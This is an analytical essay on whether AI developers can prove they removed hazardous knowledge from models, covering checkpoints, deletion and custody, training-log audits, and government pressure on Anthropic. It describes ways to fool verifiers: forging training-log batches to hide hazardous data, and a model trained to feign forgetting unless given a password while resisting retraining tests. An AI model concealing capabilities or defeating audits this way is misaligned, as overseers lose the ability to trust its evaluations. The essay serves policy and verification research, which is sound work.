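| The hazardous documents | Can teach a reduced model the subject |
| The filter and its labels | Pick those documents out of any copy of the corpus |
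| Older or unrestricted models | May already have the knowledge |
| Staff, processors and training software | Can produce a new model without the removal |

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights that a developer saves partway through training, usually so that a crash doesn't erase weeks of work. O'Brien and colleagues published one for their unfiltered model, saved after 500 billion of its 550 billion training tokens. If a company deleted the finished unfiltered model but left such a checkpoint on a server, it would lose only the last eleventh of the training.

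A filter labels each document hazardous or harmless, so its output is also an index to the hazardous ones. O'Brien and colleagues drew most of their text from a public collection of web pages. A developer in their position could destroy every document it had removed, then download the collection again and use the index to find them. If it had destroyed the index but kept the filter, it could run the filter again. Running it took the team about a day and a half on 80 high-end processors.

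No company can give up everything in the last row and remain an AI developer. It also can't block access to the published literature, which its staff can always paste into a prompt. At most, it can make recovering the knowledge by other routes about as expensive as training a new model.

### The same attack on two budgets

The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues substantially resisted fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text. How much protection that offers depends on who is paying for the fine-tuning. The team estimates training computation by multiplying a constant by the number of weights and the number of tokens. An attack that adjusts every weight uses the same constant and the same weights as the original training, so only the tokens differ:

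share of the original computation = 305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.055 per cent

The attack took 17 hours on two processors, or 34 processor-hours. At the same speed, the original training would take about 61,000 processor-hours. If the work divided evenly across 80 such processors, the attack would take about 25 minutes and the original training about 32 days.

A hobbyist could afford 34 processor-hours too, because the model is small. Suppose training a much larger model cost $1 billion, an invented figure. The same share of that cost would be about $550,000, which hardly any hobbyist could pay but which is a minor expense for a company that has just spent a billion. The hobbyist would also have to find suitable text, while the developer already has the text its filter collected.

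The models still lagged behind after 305 million tokens, so catching up this way takes more, but the experiment doesn't show how much more. This lower bound applies only to the attacks that the team tried. They acknowledge that other attacks could work better, and a better one might need fewer tokens.

The amount of filtered-out text suggests a rough upper limit on the compute needed to restore the missing knowledge. The strict filter removed between 8 and 10 per cent of documents, depending on the stage of training. If those documents were of average length, they contained about 47 billion tokens, and training on all of them once would take under three days on the 80 processors. O'Brien and colleagues didn't try this, but a model trained on everything the filter removed should know nearly as much as an unfiltered one. A developer that kept the documents would then need at most about a twelfth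 of the compute it had already used for training.

### Deletion and custody

A developer could wipe the original weights in front of a witness, but this would show only that one set of disks no longer held them. Copies might remain on a backup, a contractor's test server or an engineer's laptop, and a copy works exactly as well as the original.

Regulators have ordered companies to delete models. The US Federal Trade Commission's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo-storage company, required it to delete the models it had built from its users' photos. An order like this can't prove that the models are gone, but it creates penalties for keeping them and gives employees who know of a hidden copy a reason to report it. A developer that deletes its weights voluntarily could take on a similar liability by formally declaring the deletion to a regulator, or by signing a contract that penalises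 it if its claim is false.

A developer's promises can also require it to keep hazardous knowledge. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic pledged to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, partly because old models are valuable to researchers. Claude Fable 5 is publicly released, and its weights contain everything that the restricted Mythos 5's weights do. Even if Anthropic removed all hazardous biology knowledge from its next model, the pledge would oblige it to keep Fable 5's weights.

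Outside custody could preserve the hazardous knowledge while removing it from the developer's control. The developer would hand the original weights to a court or a government safety institute and keep no copy. Or it could encrypt the weights and split the key among five institutions, any three of which could together unlock them. Either arrangement would suit removable modules like GRAM's particularly well, since they are much smaller than the whole model and the developer could keep selling the rest.

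Custody shows that the developer needs the custodian's consent to use the copy it holds, but can't show that no other copy exists. The custodian also becomes a principal, and thieves or a government can target it. Splitting the key among several institutions reduces that risk and fits Forethought's advice to share dangerous capabilities among several trusted bodies, though five institutions in one country may all have to obey the same government.

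### Auditing a training run

A developer that filtered its data might want to prove that the hazardous documents never went into its model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) examines whether a model's owner can prove such a claim. Its motivation is privacy law, which can let people withdraw their data from a model, but the problem is much the same.

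The weights alone can't show what data a model was trained on, because different training data can produce the same weights. The owner might therefore keep a log of the weights at each training step and the batch of examples that led to the next. An auditor would repeat some of the steps and check that the weights came out nearly the same. The auditor usually can't require an exact match, because computers differ slightly in how they round numbers.

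An owner can cheat by replacing the examples in the log and leaving the weights unchanged. Each training step averages the changes that the examples in a batch would make to the weights, and different examples can produce the same average. Suppose a batch contains a hazardous paper that would raise a certain weight by 5 and a harmless page that would lower it by 1, for an average rise of 2. Two harmless pages that would raise the weight by 3 and by 1 produce the same average, so the owner can log those instead, and the auditor's calculation will still match the logged weights.

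A real forgery has to match every weight at once, but large batches make this easier because their averages vary less. Let σ² be how much the change varies from one example to another, and *b* the number of examples in a batch. The chance that a random batch's average is more than ε away from the overall average is at most

σ² ÷ (*b* × ε²)

If σ² is 1 and ε is 0.1, this is 10 per cent for a batch of 1,000 and 1 per cent for a batch of 10,000, so most large batches are nearly interchangeable.

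Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. For each training step that had used a particular image, they drew random batches without that image and kept the one that came closest to producing the same weights. With batches of 1,000 images, the mismatch in the weights was about a millionth.

Such logs were first designed to catch people who steal a finished model and claim to have trained it. A thief would have to invent an entire log, but an owner who wants to cheat already has the real one and needs to alter only a few entries. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an owner can prove only that it followed a particular procedure, and only if that procedure allows outside scrutiny.

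Later work is more encouraging for auditors. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) found that existing forgeries often produce mismatches thousands of times larger than rounding does, or more, so an auditor could easily detect them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) argues that data capable of forging a step is so rare and atypical that statistical tests on the logged batches could expose it.

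Forging should also be harder for a whole subject than for one image. Training on thousands of virology papers changes a model in ways that training on recipes and football reports doesn't. *The Measure of Deception* notes that retraining is especially likely to produce a different model when the missing data forms a distinct class or cluster. An auditor can also ask the model about virology, whereas there may be no question that reveals whether it was trained on a particular image.

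The owner may not want to show an auditor its data or weights. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic technique that lets someone prove they did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. The method includes defences against two known kinds of forgery.

Even a perfect proof that the public model was never trained on hazardous documents would not show whether the company had trained another model that was. To rule that out, an auditor would have to account in very fine detail for everything the company's processors had done. Suppose a company's total computing equalled that of O'Brien and colleagues' original training run, and an auditor could account for 99 per cent of it. The company could not hide a second full run, but 18 fine-tuning runs like those of O'Brien and colleagues would fit into the missing 1 per cent. An audit of computing is therefore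 most useful when a company has destroyed its original models and its hazardous documents, and so would need a long training run to regain the capability.

### A password only the developer knows

Outsiders could instead try to recover the knowledge themselves and treat failure as evidence that it is gone. Roger worries that this evidence could one day be worthless.

A developer could train a model to act as if it had forgotten a subject unless the prompt contains a password. Today, testers without the password would have a good chance of exposing the trick, since a little fine-tuning brings back most hidden knowledge. But if someone invents a way to make models truly resistant to fine-tuning, the developer could use it on the model with the password. Testers with full access to the weights could then run Deeb and Roger's retraining test, see the model still score at chance, and conclude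 that the developer had removed the knowledge. The developer could still type the password and get an answer. A random password of 20 letters has about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities, far too many for testers to try.

Honest developers would have a problem too. If a method can hide knowledge this well behind a password, it may also leave the knowledge in a model that has no password, and neither the testers nor the developer could tell.

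Roger doubts that any defence will resist fine-tuning by an attacker with full access and decent resources. That is bad for open-weight safety, but his test relies on such defences failing, because retraining can reveal hidden knowledge only if nothing blocks the retraining. Progress on tamper resistance therefore makes removal harder to verify. If a new method leaves a model's score near chance after retraining, as unlearning in the minor components did for biology, the method may have erased the facts, or it may just be better at blocking the retraining.

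If an auditor has checked the training data, a developer can answer this worry better with filtering, because a password can't unlock facts that the model never learned.

### Restricting data and making agreements

Deletion, custody and audits all deal with what the developer already has. Another approach is to keep the most hazardous data from reaching the developer. A laboratory could withhold its most dangerous measurements or release them only to vetted researchers. AI research has a small precedent in the WMDP forget set, where people have to apply for access to the biology papers.

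Whoever controls the data can record who received it. That record is better evidence than a developer's own word, though it can't rule out that someone passed the data on. Restricting access also works poorly for anything already published. The papers in the WMDP set came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, so a person who was refused access to the set could still collect many of them. A rich company could also pay a laboratory to repeat withheld measurements, and a state may have its own laboratory.

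Agreements among developers address a different obstacle, the motive to keep the capability. If one company deletes its best biology model, drug companies may take their business to a rival that hasn't. A company might therefore delete its model only if its rivals do too. An agreement could commit them all to do so and to accept the same audits.

But signing an agreement doesn't prove that the companies have kept to it. Each company would have a reason to keep a copy in case the others did, and the others couldn't search its storage. If a developer outside the agreement released a comparable model with open weights, every member could download it.

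### When a government wants the capability

A developer may sincerely want to give up a capability that a government wants it to have. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives some idea of how well a policy and a missing capability would each withstand government pressure, although that dispute was about permitted uses rather than missing knowledge.

One difference is time. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials met Anthropic's chief executive on a Tuesday in February and gave the company until Friday to accept their terms. A company can change a usage policy in three days, but it can't pretrain a large model that quickly. A longer process gives courts and legislators a chance to intervene and employees who object time to talk to the press.

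The law may also treat restrictions in a contract differently from restrictions trained into a model. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, the government could have demanded the existing Claude without the contract's restrictions, or gone further and demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove the restrictions from the model itself. It was unsettled whether the Defense Production Act lets the government compel a company to provide a product it doesn't currently make. A retrained model looks more like a new product than the existing model under new terms does.

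A developer that had truly removed a capability could use that argument. The argument would be much weaker for a developer that had kept the original weights, because the government would be asking for a file that already existed. Keeping the original weights therefore makes compulsion easier to justify legally and quicker to carry out.

The courts didn't decide this. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the threat by that Friday and chosen to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Removing a capability may not protect a developer from such a penalty. According to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), when an appeals court upheld one of the designations in September, the majority cited Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic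 From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the majority thought Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after deployment.

A court might apply the same reasoning to a developer that had trained a model without knowledge the military wanted, though a gap disclosed in advance would look less like sabotage. The ruling allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier but doesn't require the supplier to build anything, so the developer could lose its contracts and still withhold the capability.

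The ruling may not stand. Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing in October, arguing that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the petition in November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant a rehearing.

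In a parallel case in California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in August and struck down a designation made under a different law. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she also noted the government's continuing talks with Anthropic about using Mythos for sensitive work. The government was still interested in Anthropic's most restricted product while calling the company a security risk, and that interest was possible only because the product existed.

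A missing capability does less to stop a state that can wait. Such a state could obtain the reduced model and have its own scientists retrain it on its own data, or it could turn to another developer. It could also order a company to preserve the original weights before they are deleted, so a company that routinely destroys its originals before anyone asks for them is in a much safer legal position than one that destroys them after receiving an ultimatum.
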